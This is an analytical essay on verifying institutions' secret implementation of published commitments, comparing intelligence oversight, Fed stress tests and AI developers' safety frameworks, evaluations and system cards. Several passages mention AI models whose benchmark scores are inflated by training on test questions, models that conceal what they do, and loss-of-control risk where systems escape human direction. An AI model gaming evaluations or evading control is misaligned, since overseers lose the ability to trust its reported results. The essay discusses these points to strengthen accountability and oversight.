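# Holding institutions to published safety commitments when their implementation is secret

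## What is published, what is withheld and what accountability requires

Institutions often make a commitment in public and carry it out in secret. A security service may announce that it accepts an inspector's recommendation on how long to keep intercepted phone calls, then decline to say what it changed. An artificial intelligence (AI) company may promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, then keep the tests secret. Both can have good reasons for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to find out whether or how the promise was carried out.

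A published commitment is any public statement by an institution of what it will do, including accepting someone else's recommendation. Implementation covers the steps the institution then takes and the evidence that it took them. An overseer is a body with authority to question and judge the institution, such as a parliamentary committee, an inspector, a court or a regulator. A cleared reviewer is an outsider who may see secret material on condition of not disclosing it.

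### Accountability as a relationship

In politics, "accountability" can mean honesty, openness or good management in general. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed defining it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and then pass judgement, which may have consequences for the actor. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences can be a fine or a resignation, but bad publicity also counts.

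Bovens considered that last step essential because, he argued, an actor who faces no possible penalty is only supplying information. He likewise denied that transparency amounts to accountability, since an institution can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds one element to his scheme, the standards against which the forum judges. In the cases considered here, the published commitment supplies the standard. It is useful even when everything else is secret, because without it the forum would have to decide what the institution should have done before asking whether the institution did it.

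Secrecy damages some steps of accountability more than others. When the forum is the public, acting through voters, journalists and campaign groups, secrecy blocks the first step outright, because the institution withholds the account of its conduct. The later steps remain open in principle, because a journalist can still ask questions, a voter can still form a view and a legislature can still cut a budget. But the journalist cannot tell a full answer from an evasive one, and the voter may punish an agency that did the work and forgive one that did not. Questions, verdicts and penalties cannot be properly directed unless someone has established what happened. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose list of what accountability involves begins with "establishing facts".

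An outside forum with access to the secrets can learn whether an agency has fixed its problems, even if the public does not. The US Senate has had a permanent intelligence committee since 1976 and the House since 1977. According to *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2018), oversight lets Congress determine whether programmes closed to the public are legal and ethical. Under a 1989 law, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also has an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The inspector general must keep the two committees informed of serious problems and of the agency's progress in correcting them.

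Overseers of this kind tend to be weaker at the last step. *Strategies for Engagement Between Civil Society and Intelligence Oversight Bodies* (Franklin and King, 2018), which draws on interviews with overseers and campaigners in eight countries, reports that overseers commonly have access to classified material but that many can only recommend rule changes, not order them. Bovens had noticed the same thing about ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose waste and suggest remedies but rely on parliament to apply the pressure. He called this diagonal accountability. If parliament acts mainly when the public is paying attention, secrecy can weaken the penalty even where the overseer has seen everything.

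### Four layers

An institution can be open about one part of a commitment and closed about another, so it helps to separate four layers:

- **Text:** the wording of the promise or recommendation.
- **Status:** whether the institution has done it, is doing it or has not done it.
- **Evidence:** whatever supports the claimed status, such as logs, test results or an inspector's findings.
- **Method:** how the institution did the work, or how it or somebody else tested it.

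An invented case shows what an outsider loses with each. An inspector tells a security service to delete, within 90 days, its recordings of people it is not investigating. The service agrees. A year later it announces that it has complied, and adds that its auditors examined 2,000 recordings and found four that had been kept past the limit.

If the service withholds the text, the public reads that it has carried out "recommendation 7" and that a check found four failures, but cannot tell whether the retention limit is 90 days or nine years. If the service publishes the text but withholds the status, the public cannot tell whether the four recordings kept past the limit, out of 2,000 checked, came from a finished programme or from a trial in one office. If it withholds the evidence, the public knows the rule, hears that the work is complete and may even learn how the auditors draw their samples,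 but has only the service's word for the result. The damage is subtler if the service withholds the method, because the figure of four in 2,000 is public and looks reassuring. But if the auditors drew all 2,000 from a database that erases old files automatically, the figure has no bearing on the copies that analysts keep in their own folders.

Franklin and King describe regular meetings between campaign groups and the privacy officers of US intelligence agencies. The officers said that the groups' advice had influenced policy decisions, but they are not allowed to disclose which policies changed, so the groups find it hard to measure what their advice achieves. Goodwill in the meetings does not make up for this missing information about what was adopted.

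Institutions seldom withhold a whole layer. They may redact a document by removing passages before publication, or release a gist, which is a public summary of secret evidence, leaving out anything harmful to disclose. They may also publish a status report that lists each recommendation as done, under way or not done, with or without supporting evidence.

Some information goes unpublished even though it does not need to be secret. The Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office, a former British oversight body, kept an informal "wish list" of things that campaigners wanted to know. Franklin and King found that many items on it had never needed secrecy. The staff had left them out of public reports because they had not realized that anyone was confused or interested. A gap in the record is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and asking is sometimes enough to fill it.

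### Was it done, was it done well, and did it work?

An outsider may want to know whether an institution has done what it promised, whether it has done it well, or whether the measure has worked, and the answers can differ. In the invented case, the service has done what it promised if it set up a deletion routine and runs it. It has done it well if the routine reaches every copy, including backups. The measure has worked if analysts can listen to fewer recordings of people under no suspicion. The service might run the routine faultlessly and find that its analysts now copy out the interesting calls on day 89. It might also ignore the rule and cause no harm, because nobody ever opened the old recordings.

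The three questions require different layers of information. An outsider who trusts the institution can answer the first from the status alone, but one who does not will need the evidence. Answering the second, whether the work was good, usually requires the method as well. The third is harder because the answer may depend on facts about the world that the institution never collected. These questions correspond roughly to the three sorts of data that Bovens listed as what an actor may owe its forum, which cover the performance of tasks, procedures and outcomes.

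Reviewers who have full access often check only whether an institution follows its rules, not whether those rules are good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, separate a compliance review, which checks whether an AI company is following its own published rules, from an adequacy review, which asks whether those rules and the way the company applies them are enough to contain the risk. A company could pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. Franklin and King draw a similar distinction in intelligence oversight. Almost all of the bodies they studied check whether an agency obeys the law, while only some ask whether the agency should be running the programme at all.

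### Intelligence agencies and AI developers

In intelligence oversight, an outside inspector or committee usually investigates the agency and recommends remedies for any faults it finds, which the agency accepts or rejects. The stated reason for secrecy is national security, since an account of how an agency collects information could help its targets avoid collection. In all eight countries that Franklin and King examined, overseers must also send their own reports to the agencies for comment and put them through a declassification procedure before release. The agencies therefore have some influence over what the public learns of the overseers' judgements, under rules that vary by country.

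An AI developer usually writes its own commitment, and three kinds of document or activity carry most of the load.

A **safety framework** is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all tie stronger security and deployment controls to capability thresholds. Homewood and colleagues report that 12 companies had such a framework in May 2025.

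A **model evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, evaluators might give a model questions about laboratory work and compare its score with trained biologists' scores. The evaluation method consists of the test items, the procedure, the scoring and the pass mark.

A **system card**, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe it and report test results. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), OpenAI's system card for its 2025 model GPT-5 covered biological risk, cybersecurity and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave.

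These fit the four layers fairly well. The framework is the text, and the system card gives the status and selected evidence. The rest of the evidence and much of the method stay inside the company. Homewood and colleagues, who rated the confidentiality of sources a reviewer might use, marked system cards as public and evaluation results as highly confidential.

The safety framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, shows how much depends on the layers that are withheld. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from it. G42 pairs each capability threshold, including those for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, with a level of protection that must be in place before a model reaches the threshold. At the third level, protection in deployment should be "strong enough to resist sophisticated attempts to jailbreak or otherwise misuse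 the model" (to jailbreak a model is to trick it past its safeguards). This promise is public and reasonably specific, but readers cannot tell from the framework's text whether a given safeguard is strong enough, because that depends on who attacked it, for how long and with what skill.

Published results can leave the same gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns of reports that describe a model as scoring "above human average" without defining which humans, though the average virologist would be a very different baseline from the average member of the public. It also warns of reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In both cases the developer ran the test, but the reader cannot tell whether it was a good one. Such omissions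 are common. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories of information present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often fell below 50%. Readers cannot tell from these counts whether a developer withheld the information or never produced it.

Developers have three reasons for secrecy that differ from those of an intelligence agency. First, a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain knowledge useful for building one. Second, details of how a company builds and tests its models have commercial value. The third reason concerns the accuracy of the tests themselves. If the questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score stops measuring the model's ability. A company that publishes its questions to prove it tested properly may therefore make its next round of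 tests less accurate, so some secrecy about method helps keep the results useful to outsiders.

The other large difference is the forum. An intelligence agency answers to bodies with a legal right to ask, while a developer that follows its own framework gives account to society more or less voluntarily, which is closer to what Bovens called horizontal accountability. He doubted that such arrangements always qualify as accountability, because the power to judge and penalise is often missing. The developer may also be the only party that knows the facts. Homewood and colleagues note that the people who implement a safety framework know far more about compliance than everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers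 test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well their protective measures work.

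## Three views of how much must be public

There are three views of how much an institution should tell the public about how it keeps its promises. On the secrecy view, implementation should stay secret because publishing it does too much damage. On the cleared-review view, cleared reviewers should see everything and publish their conclusions. On the public-evidence view, the evidence itself should be public so that outsiders can judge it for themselves. Few people argue for telling the public nothing or everything, and few writers hold any of the three views in a pure form. Some of the best arguments for secrecy come from people who also want strong oversight.

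### The case for keeping implementation secret

An institution cannot choose who reads what it publishes. David Anderson, a barrister and former independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism legislation, makes this point in *2017 Terrorist Attacks MI5 and CTP Reviews Implementation Stock-Take* (2019), the public summary of his check on reforms at the security service MI5 and the counter-terrorism police. He wrote that terrorists and hostile states read published material carefully and try to exploit whatever they learn from it about their opponents' strengths and weaknesses. He included any information "from which sensitive tradecraft can be inferred", so the risk extends to facts that look harmless. For example, in the invented case of the service that agrees to delete recordings within 90 days, someone who suspects that the service once recorded him can use the time limit to work out when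 an old call has become safe.

In a review for the CIA's journal of *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), a book by the political theorist Rahul Sagar, Jason Manosevitz argued that unauthorised disclosures can cut off information that national security leaders rely on. An agency will have trouble demonstrating such a loss, because the best proof would be the intelligence it no longer receives.

Secrecy may also make internal reviews more honest. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is unreliable will probably say so in a memo that only colleagues will read, but may soften the wording if a journalist could one day quote it. The legal scholar Laura Donohue, in *(S//REL) (Dys)functional Secrecy and the Law*, examines four settings in which governments keep secrets and finds that secrecy in deliberation "carries with it significant advantages". Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* makes a related complaint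 about open legislatures, which the Independent Institute summarizes as saying that transparency has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that democracies often attend only to the benefits. This is an argument for keeping the discussion secret, but it gives little reason to hide what the participants decided or whether anyone acted on it.

Companies also worry that rivals will copy their safeguards or training methods. A developer that expects this may do less of the research, or may describe it so vaguely that readers learn little.

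### What a regulator gains by hiding its test

A bank can prepare for a known test without reducing its risks, much as an AI developer can train a model on known test questions. Two economists have analysed this problem formally. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to run stress tests, which project how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe downturn. The Fed makes the projections with its own models, which it long described only in broad terms. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, explained in a 2016 speech, "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks would take whatever risks the models failed to capture. The banks complained that even if they prepared as well as they could, they might still fail unexpectedly and at a cost.

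*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) puts both complaints into one mathematical model. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, ω, but the regulator has only an estimate, s, from its stress-test model. The bank prefers the risky asset whatever ω is, because other people would bear part of the damage from a collapse. For society, the risky asset is worthwhile only when ω is high enough. If the bank buys the risky asset, the regulator passes the bank only if s reaches a pass mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost, c, such as a fall in its share price.

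If the regulator reveals s before the bank invests, the bank knows whether it will pass. It then games the test by buying the risky asset whenever it will pass, even when it knows that the estimate is far too generous, so its knowledge of the asset no longer affects its decision.

If the regulator keeps s secret, the bank has to work out its chance of passing, which is higher for sounder assets. It buys the risky asset only if

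P(ω) × u(ω) ≥ (1 − P(ω)) × c

where P(ω) is the chance of passing and u(ω) is the bank's gain from the asset. Fear of failing now keeps the bank away from bad assets. The trouble is that it can keep the bank away from good ones too, and then society loses investment that it would have wanted.

The figures below are invented, with payoffs that follow an example in the paper, and show how large each effect can be. Each bank has $1 to invest. The safe asset returns $1. The risky asset returns $2 in normal times and between $0 and $1 in a crisis, with every value equally likely. The chance of a crisis is 20%, and a crisis at a bank that holds the risky asset costs society a further $3.50. The bank expects to gain 60 to 80 cents more from the risky asset than from the safe one, but society gains only if the risky asset would be worth more than 50 cents in a crisis. The last two columns of the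 table give society's average gain per bank, compared with every bank holding the safe asset.

| Cost to the bank of failing | Chance of passing, from worst asset to best | Lowest crisis value the bank accepts under secrecy | Society's gain if the regulator reveals s | Society's gain if the regulator hides s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | 25% to 75% | $0.50 | 0.8 cents | 1.7 cents |
| $2.00 | 25% to 75% | $0.94 | 0.8 cents | 0.4 cents |
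| $2.00 | 55% to 93% | $0.50 | 0.6 cents | 2.2 cents |

When failing costs the bank 70 cents, secrecy doubles society's gain. When failing costs $2, the bank avoids nearly every asset, and society would do better if the regulator revealed its estimate. But the regulator can instead make the test easier, as in the bottom row. The bank then becomes less cautious, but it still cannot foresee its result, so it has no reason to buy the worst assets. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better by hiding its estimate than by revealing it.

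If the regulator lacks that freedom and must apply one pass mark to banks that differ greatly, full disclosure becomes the better choice. The two economists explain why in a post of the same title for Duke University (2020). An easier test reassures banks that fear failing, but it also lets reckless ones take excessive risks.

Telling banks a little can also be better than telling them nothing. The regulator might promise to announce when its estimate for an asset is especially high. If no announcement comes, the bank infers that the estimate is lower and becomes more careful. But if the regulator does make the announcement, the bank will buy the asset no matter how bad it knows the asset to be. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Leitner and Williams (2023) write that some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little harm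 to society.

Critics of the Fed's secrecy object that outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden models are any good. Leitner and Williams assume that the regulator's estimate, though noisy, tends to be higher for better assets. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that confidentiality hinders independent checks of the models' performance, and uses data from 2008 to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at great cost. Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, would have the Fed disclose everything unless secrecy prevents a "specific, serious and immediate public harm", such as a financial panic, or encourages firms to share proprietary information voluntarily. In 2019 the Fed began to explain more, and illustrated how its models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. According to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*, the Fed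 has since made another transparency proposal, which lawmakers are challenging.

Leitner and Williams's model describes an examiner who hides a test from the party taking it. Under most AI safety frameworks, the developer designs, runs and marks the test, so the model supports less secrecy in AI than it may seem to. Keeping the questions from the public reduces the chance that they enter training data by accident, but it does not stop the developer from training its AI model to answer them. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when an outside body writes the questions and the developer has not seen them.

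Even in the stress-test model, the regulator publicly announces in advance what it will disclose and what pass mark it will apply, and the bank knows both before it invests. The model therefore does not support a developer that wants to hide its pass mark as well as its questions. The best policy also requires the regulator to fail some banks that it would rather pass once it has seen its own estimates. If those estimates stay secret, the public cannot tell whether the regulator has started passing such banks, so someone with access would have to check.

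### The case for cleared reviewers

Anderson recognized that disclosure could be dangerous, but he wrote that outside oversight bodies "must continue to see everything" and must publish their conclusions as far as national security allows.

This arrangement is attractive because inspectors need to see far more to find out what happened than they need to publish. An inspector who wants to know whether a service deletes its old recordings has to open analysts' folders, question the engineers and look through the backups. The public may need only one sentence, such as "The service deletes recordings on time except in one department." Publishing that sentence would help terrorists very little and would tell voters something the service might never have volunteered.

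Anderson thought that Parliament and the public have a legitimate interest in understanding why counter-terrorism powers are said to be necessary, how the authorities interpret them and, in broad terms, how they use them. Without that knowledge people cannot give informed consent to the laws. He called scrutiny by cleared bodies "an essential supplement to such knowledge, but not a substitute for it".

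Anderson wanted the public to know about the services' powers. He was more cautious about their operations, which include much of what a service does to carry out an inspector's recommendations, and thought that nobody should disclose sensitive tradecraft without "a sufficiently compelling reason in the public interest". So on his account, scrutiny by people with security clearance supplements what the public knows about the services' powers, and comes close to replacing what it might have known about their operations.

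The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, makes a similar distinction. In a 2014 report on a programme that collected telephone call records, it recommended that the scope of surveillance powers affecting Americans be public. In an explanation reprinted in its *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022), PCLOB distinguished "the purposes and framework" of a surveillance power from facts about particular people or operations. It held that the government should publish the purposes and framework but keep sensitive operational details classified.

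The Board added that if the words of a statute do not show how much power the government claims, the government should also publish the key elements of its legal analysis. This applies both to the uses officials intend when a law passes and to new interpretations they adopt later. Officials may keep secret how they apply a statute in a particular case, but only while the use of the technique in that case is itself secret.

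A similar rule for AI would require companies to publish more than a safety framework. G42 has already publicly promised safeguards "strong enough" to resist sophisticated misuse, but the meaning of that promise depends on how the company interprets "strong enough". By the Board's reasoning, G42 should publish that interpretation but could keep records of individual attacks private.

The Board's line still leaves a lot of implementation secret, because the public can know what an agency claims the power to do without knowing what it did. The 2022 report by the Board's staff gives the status of recommendations on two surveillance laws and a presidential directive. It leaves out the recommendations on particular activities of the CIA and the NSA, the main US eavesdropping agency, because the assessments of those were still classified. The staff planned to send the assessments to Congress and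 then discuss with the agencies what they could release.

### The case for publishing the evidence

By September 2026, AI companies and researchers were discussing whether outside evaluators could verify promises to slow development or follow safety policies. Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this was the wrong place to start.

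Her subject is loss of control, the risk that powerful AI systems escape human direction. She calls the science of that risk "nascent". Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Uncertainty about how fast AI systems might improve themselves makes it difficult to put a confident limit on the risk, even over a few months. She also thinks the companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly. For now, she thinks producing evidence matters more than verifying claims.

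Company accounts are a useful comparison. Accountants share rules about what counts as revenue or debt, so a reader can rely on a competent auditor's short opinion without seeing the invoices. Without such rules, two honest auditors could reach opposite opinions from the same invoices, and a reader who saw only one opinion would not know how easily it could have been the opposite. If Cotra is right about the science, AI evaluators are in much the same position as those auditors. She writes that outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

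She also expects public evidence to improve the standards the industry eventually adopts. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because it is socially and legally hard to share details privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry currently know too little to contribute much. If they could contribute, they would probably weigh safety against speed differently, because they gain less from going faster. Public evidence also helps readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one.

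Cotra counts it as a benefit when competitors learn from one another, while companies cite this as a reason for secrecy. Who is right depends on the method the competitors would learn. A technique for catching a model that conceals what it is doing would help the public most if every developer used it. The public has less reason to want a technique for building more capable models to spread. Some techniques do both, and Cotra and the companies have a real disagreement about whether those should be kept secret.

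She does not ask for complete disclosure. She accepts that evaluators have limited time and must redact some material to protect intellectual property. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can.

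Her argument is harder to apply to tests of biological or chemical knowledge, where publishing the evidence can be dangerous. It also depends on the fact that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure loss-of-control risk. If they came to agree, outsiders could learn much more from a competent evaluator's short verdict and would have less need to see the evidence behind it.

Another argument for publishing evidence is that a promise nobody can check may be worse than no promise. A legislator who hears that a company tests every model may drop a bill that would have required testing. The public loses little if the company does test every model, but if it doesn't, the public has lost a legal protection and has no way to find out.

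A statement by a senior official can mislead in the same way. In March 2013 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress "No, sir" when asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. AEI's *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (2025) calls this a lie. The public learned the truth only when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents a few months later. Members of Congress who receive secret briefings could not easily have corrected the record, since they cannot lawfully disclose what they hear.

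The objection that a promise gives false reassurance is weaker when a trustworthy reviewer has checked the promise. Even an unchecked promise gives employees something to hold their managers to. Publication also does not fully prevent false reassurance. If training has inflated a model's benchmark score, the score is falsely reassuring even though everyone can read it.

### Thompson and Sagar on secrecy in a democracy

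The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that decisions about secrecy should themselves be public if the secrets are to be legitimate. Citizens can then debate whether their government should keep a certain kind of secret without knowing what the secrets contain. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* calls the essay a "seminal defense" of secrecy in democracy. An AI developer could meet Thompson's demand by announcing that it withholds its questions about pathogens, giving its reasons, and inviting debate about them. The PCLOB's staff met a small part of it when they said publicly that the CIA and NSA assessments existed and were classified.

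This is a stricter demand than an older test that philosophers trace to Immanuel Kant, in which an official considers whether the principle behind a policy could survive being made public. An official can run that test in private, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it could allow actual secrecy. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher David Luban, who thought officials are most likely to write policies that could withstand publicity when those policies are more likely to be made public.

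The main difficulty for Thompson is that explaining a secret may give it away. Sagar considered whether judges could make officials explain why they cannot acknowledge a secret programme, but had little confidence in the idea. Manosevitz agreed, and thought it would be "nearly impossible" to give such an explanation in public without compromising the details. This objection is serious for a single programme but much less so for general rules. A government endangers no informants by announcing that it will never name them. Leitner and Williams's regulator similarly publishes a rule about what it will hide before hiding it.

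Sagar's own argument is a problem for cleared review. In Manosevitz's summary of *Secrets and Leaks*, the problem starts with the executive's control over information. Judges are badly placed to estimate the harm a disclosure would do, and they often side with the government. Pressing them to weigh harms against benefits would only politicise the courts. Congress has to rely on the executive for information, and members who are briefed cannot lawfully investigate in public unless the matter becomes public some other way. *Secrecy Surrogates* reports that legal scholars and political scientists have long complained of this "near total control over secret government information".

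In a short piece on Marshal Zeringue's blog (2013), Sagar wrote that "secrecy regulators" cannot offer a stable solution, because citizens will sooner or later question the legitimacy of a regulator whose decisions they cannot see. He pointed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and had approved NSA operations that Snowden later exposed. The public then criticised the court as well as the agency.

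Sagar finds that leakers and the press uncover questionable activities more effectively than courts or Congress do. But he objects that they are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", and that they too are poorly placed to judge what the public should know. He does not conclude that governments should publish everything. He leaves the dilemma largely unsolved, which Manosevitz thinks is realistic.

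Steve Vladeck, in Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes*, drew a different lesson from the Snowden affair, blaming a breakdown in the oversight arrangement that Congress had reached in the 1970s. This matters for cleared review because Congress could repair a particular arrangement but could do little about a flaw common to all secret overseers.

Later events also suggest that an overseer's secrecy need not be permanent. After a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, US intelligence agencies searched for surveillance court opinions and orders that contained a significant interpretation of law. They identified 79 from July 2003 onwards, but the search did not cover the court's first 25 years. According to the PCLOB, the agencies released 73 in redacted form and the remaining six in August 2022. People can now check part of the court's legal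 reasoning, though often long after the decisions took effect. This partly answers Sagar, but it is little help to anyone who needs to know whether an institution is keeping a promise this year.

### Where the views part

All three views can accept that an institution should publish at least the outline of its commitment, and all three allow it to withhold something. They differ mainly over the other three layers.

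| Layer | Secrecy view | Cleared-review view | Public-evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Public in outline | Public, with the institution's reading of vague terms | Public, and precise enough for others to test |
| Status | The institution's own statement, if it makes one | The reviewer's published conclusion | Public, with the reasons for it |
| Evidence | Secret | Open to reviewers, with a gist for the public | Public, apart from necessary redactions |
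| Method | Secret | Open to reviewers | Public in enough detail for others to judge the result |

Much of the disagreement is about whether disclosure or secrecy needs to be justified. Anderson requires a compelling reason before anyone reveals sensitive tradecraft, while Guynn, writing about banks, requires the Fed to identify a specific and serious harm before it withholds anything. Often nobody knows how much damage a disclosure would do. A rule like Anderson's then keeps the material secret and a rule like Guynn's makes it public, even if the people applying them agree on every known fact.

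The views also differ in whom the public must trust. Under the secrecy view, outsiders must accept an institution's word about itself. Under cleared review, they must trust the honesty and judgement of someone else who has looked. With public evidence, they must still trust whoever collected it to be honest, but they can judge for themselves what it means.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for the sake of informed consent. A good deal of it turns on five questions:

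1. **Do institutions carry out their promises when the follow-up is hidden?** If they usually do, the secrecy view asks for a reasonable amount of trust. If they often do not, false reassurance is a serious danger.
2. **Do reviewers with full access find what matters?** The cleared-review view depends on this more than on anything else, because a reviewer who misses a failure lends the institution credibility that it has not earned.
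3. **How much harm does disclosure do?** Anderson and Tarullo both predict damage. The burden of proof matters most where evidence of it is thin.
4. **Who decides what an institution may withhold?** An institution that chooses its own redactions can hide its failures along with its methods, and Thompson's public debate about secrecy achieves little if the institution settles every actual case alone.
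5. **Can outsiders check an AI safety commitment without seeing the tests?** If they can, a developer could keep its questions secret and still show that it had done what it promised, and much of the argument over AI would lose its point.

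## Whether promises are carried out when the follow-up is hidden

If a security service will not say whether it deletes its old recordings, many people will assume it keeps them. How reasonable that assumption is depends on how often a service that does delete its recordings would have a good reason not to say so.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed when silence must mean bad news. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to promises. Suppose four agencies have each made ten promises. One has kept nine, another six, another three and the last none. Each can prove its record without expense or effort, and the public knows this.

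Suppose four agencies kept nine, six, three and none of their promises, and the public knows these figures but not which agency each belongs to. If all four stay silent, the public can only assume that each kept the average, 4.5. The agencies that kept nine and six look worse than they are, so they publish. The public then lowers its estimate for the two silent agencies to 1.5, which makes publishing worthwhile for the agency that kept three. Only the agency that kept none stays silent, and the public can infer that it kept none.

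The argument fails if disclosure is costly, if the public cannot verify it, or if the public does not know whether the agency has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models the last case. Some company managers have no news about their firm's value, and investors cannot tell which ones. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news. Investors know this, so they mark down a silent firm, but they do not assume the worst. A legitimate need for secrecy similarly lets an institution hide bad news by staying silent.

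Institutions can hide broken promises more easily when those that keep their promises often have a good reason to withhold proof. Suppose institutions keep 60 of every 100 promises and publish proof of those unless they have a good reason to withhold it, but never publicly document the 40 they break.

| Share of kept promises withheld for good reason | Silent, promise kept | Silent, promise broken | Chance that a silent institution kept its promise |
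|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 60% |

In general, if k is the share of promises that institutions keep, and w is the share of those that they withhold for good reason, the chance is

k × w ÷ (k × w + 1 − k)

Silence is strong evidence of a broken promise when good reasons for secrecy are rare, but it is no evidence when those reasons always apply. In that case, an outsider who thought a broken promise was 60% likely before the silence still thinks it is 60% likely afterwards. An institution that breaks promises therefore benefits from broad secrecy rules, even if other institutions are the ones that need them.

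The institution's general record matters as well. If it keeps 90% of its promises and stays silent about half of the ones it kept, the chance that it kept a promise it won't discuss is still 82%. That chance also rises if someone else exposes failures. If inspectors publicise half of the 40 broken promises in the middle row, the outcomes of 30 kept promises and 20 broken ones remain hidden, and the chance rises from 43% to 60%.

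An outsider needs to know how often institutions keep their promises and how often secrecy stops them from proving it. Overseers have published some figures on the first, but hardly anyone has measured the second.

### What the privacy board's count covers

The PCLOB, the US board that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, marks each recommendation with one of four terms. "Implemented" means the administration has accepted the recommendation and incorporated it into its work. "Being implemented" means the administration has accepted it and made substantial progress. "Implemented in part" means the administration has adopted some of the recommendation and has not indicated whether it will do the rest. "Not implemented" means the administration has not adopted the recommendation.

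The board's staff published these totals in 2022:

| Subject of the board's report | Recommendations | Implemented | In part | Being implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215, telephone call records | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Section 702, surveillance of foreigners abroad | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| PPD-28, a presidential directive on signals intelligence | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In total, 18 of the 26 recommendations (69%) were implemented, and the staff did not mark any as wholly "not implemented". This is a respectable record, but all 26 concern programmes and rules that the government had publicly acknowledged. The assessments stayed classified for two reviews, one of the CIA's use of financial data against the Islamic State group and the other of the NSA's use of XKEYSCORE, an analytic tool. The follow-up was most thoroughly hidden in these two cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies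 did as well on them.

The board staff's explanations are often more informative than the status ratings. The board had recommended that the government give the surveillance court random samples of the NSA's targeting decisions, so that the judges could see how the agency applied its rules. The government offered samples from time to time, but the court never asked for them. The board had earlier rated the recommendation substantially implemented. In 2022 its staff changed the status to "implemented in part", because offering documents is different from submitting them. They asked the court's staff what had happened, but the court's staff thought it inappropriate to tell an outsider. A reader who saw only the two ratings might think that the government had become less compliant.

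Another recommendation led to a promise that the government later abandoned. In 2014 the board asked the NSA to count five things every year to help show how many Americans' communications it acquires and uses under Section 702. The agency has since published figures on two of them, though without a breakdown that the board wanted. In 2016 the NSA told the board that it remained committed to developing some measure of the other three. In June 2017 Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that an accurate count was infeasible. He said it would divert critical resources and require intrusive research into people's identities. The agencies still held that position in June 2022.

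Coats may have been right about the difficulty, although the board's staff wanted the NSA to keep trying and pointed to newer statistical and cryptographic methods. The public could follow the whole episode because the board had published the request and the NSA's assurance, and Coats gave his reasons in an open hearing.

The public can sometimes check part of the evidence. The board wanted CIA analysts to write a statement of facts before they searched Section 702 data for information about an American. The CIA's rules already required this for some searches, and in 2016 the agency said it was working on the rest, which involved metadata (information about a communication other than its content). Its 2020 rules, since declassified, require a statement for both kinds of search. The public can now read the requirement but not the analysts' statements.

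A recommendation's status is also a poor guide to whether the problem is improving. The board had asked the NSA to write down criteria for judging a surveillance target's likely value, and by 2022 the NSA had not done so. Yet the share of its targeting errors caused by a weak foreign intelligence purpose fell from 23% to 11% between two consecutive six-month periods in 2018 and 2019. A single drop may be chance, but it happened without the agency taking any further action on the recommendation.

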